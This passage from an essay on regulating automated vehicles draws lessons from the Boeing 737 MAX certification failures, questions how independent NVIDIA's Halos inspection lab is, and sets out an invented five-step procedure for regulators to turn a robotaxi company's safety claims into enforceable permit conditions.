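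One party's staff wrote the House report, but other investigators reached similar conclusions about how the FAA checked Boeing's work. The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash (*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, 2021). An international panel criticised the FAA's "limited involvement" and "inadequate awareness" of how the software worked, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

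Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe" (quoted by Good Morning America). Following the same process more carefully might therefore have made little difference.

Boeing didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have attracted closer scrutiny, so vehicle authorities should decide for themselves which functions to examine closely. They should also examine how those functions work together, and require companies to hand over unfavourable test results without being asked.

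Ending delegation altogether would be unrealistic, because no authority can employ as many specialists as the industry it regulates. The international panel also wanted to improve the certification system rather than replace it. An authority with few experts would do better to examine five important claims thoroughly than to skim 500. It should choose the five itself, without letting the company know in advance.

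### What NVIDIA's inspection lab can contribute

Suppliers have begun to offer some of the checking themselves. NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for automated driving, launched Halos in March 2025 and describes it as a comprehensive safety system. Halos is partly a safety framework and partly a range of products. It covers the chips and operating system in the car, the data and simulations that developers use to train and test AI, and safeguards during design, validation and use.

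Halos includes an inspection lab that checks whether other companies have integrated their products safely with NVIDIA's. Its first members were the suppliers Ficosa, OMNIVISION, onsemi and Continental. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, the lab first gives the customer its checklists, then runs a series of audits that each end with a list of open points, and finally issues a report.

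The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) shows what the lab may inspect and how:

- It inspects hardware, software and cybersecurity largely against NVIDIA's own safety manuals, which build on ISO standards.
- It inspects the use of AI in safety functions against ISO/PAS 8800.
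- It covers parts of six UN regulations, including those on steering, emergency braking and automated lane-keeping. The list dates from June 2025, a year before WP.29 adopted Regulation No. 185.
- For every item, the method is a "review of documentation". The accreditation doesn't cover driving tests.

The certificate classes the lab as a "Type C (second party) body". A second party, unlike a third party, has its own interest in the product. NVIDIA promises "impartial assessments", and ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) says the accreditation verifies the lab's competence and impartiality. But an inspector can be impartial, in that it treats every customer alike, without being independent. NVIDIA wrote most of the manuals, and it benefits when more products work with its platform.

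Suppose, hypothetically, that NVIDIA's manual requires a camera to send a warning when dirt covers its lens. The lab is well placed to check the design of that warning because it knows the platform as well as anyone. But if the manual doesn't mention spray from lorries, a camera that can't see through spray can pass. The lab would have to find fault with its own company's manual to notice the problem.

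An approval authority can therefore use the certificate as evidence that a part meets NVIDIA's integration requirements, but not that those requirements are sufficient or that the complete car drives safely. NVIDIA itself describes final certification by an outside agency as a separate assessment, and NVIDIA (2025) presents the lab's reports as material for technical services and certification agencies to use in type approval.

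The difficulty comes when those agencies rely too heavily on the reports. TÜV Rheinland expects the reports to support its certification work, and another certifier, CertX, recognises them. Suppose that one in ten products has a serious flaw, that an inspector misses one flaw in five, and that sound products always pass. After one inspection, about 2.2% of the products that passed are flawed. After a second, independent inspection, the figure falls to about 0.4%. If the second inspector only reads the first one's report, the figure stays at 2.2%, even though each product that passed now has two certificates.

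The authority should therefore ask each certifier what it tested itself. A sensible division would have the supplier's lab check the integration, a third party examine the supplier's platform and manuals, and the authority or its technical service test the whole vehicle. Part of this already exists, since TÜV Rheinland has independently assessed NVIDIA's driving software against UN requirements on complex electronics.

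### A procedure for regulators

In this invented example, a robotaxi company's framework contains three sentences: "We test extensively", "Our cars stop for 99.9% of stopped school buses" and "We will suspend service in any city after a serious collision". A regulator could turn the framework into something enforceable in five steps.

Regulators should separate commitments from claims that need evidence. The sentence about suspending service is a commitment, which the regulator can write into a permit once the company has defined "serious". The 99.9% figure is a claim that needs evidence. "We test extensively" is too vague to be either, so the regulator should either ignore it or ask the company to replace it.

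**The regulator asks for thresholds and raw data.** The company discloses that the 99.9% comes from 3,000 encounters with three failures. With so few, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 390, at 95% confidence. The individual records may also show that all three failures happened in low sun, which can't be seen from an average. If the fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a day, 99.9% means one illegal pass every school day. The regulator decides that this is too many and requires 99.99%.

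**The authority should test the company's claims independently.** A track test can't confirm 99.99% reliability, because that would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, by the same formula as for robotaxi deaths. The authority should use its few tests in the conditions where the company's data are weakest, which here means low sun. In 2018 an automated test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing a dark street, although its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night.

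A fleet that just meets the 99.99% target would illegally pass about two buses in a month of 20 school days. The permit could ban the cars from school routes after any month with eight or more illegal passes, until the authority accepts a correction. By chance alone, a fleet that just meets the target would reach eight about once in 900 months, while a fleet at 99.9% would do so almost every month. The authority should also investigate individual cases. A limited ban is a more credible threat than withdrawing the whole permit, because officials will be less reluctant to use it.

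**The authority should revise its tests after incidents.** If low sun caused the failures, it should add low sun to the tests for every operator, including those that haven't had a failure yet. It also needs common definitions, because inspectors can't spot a pattern if each one records the same fault differently. The meat inspectors had this problem with repeat violations, according to Coglianese and Lazer. A serious incident should trigger an immediate review. The two 737 MAX crashes were less than five months apart, so an annual review could easily have come too late to prevent the second.
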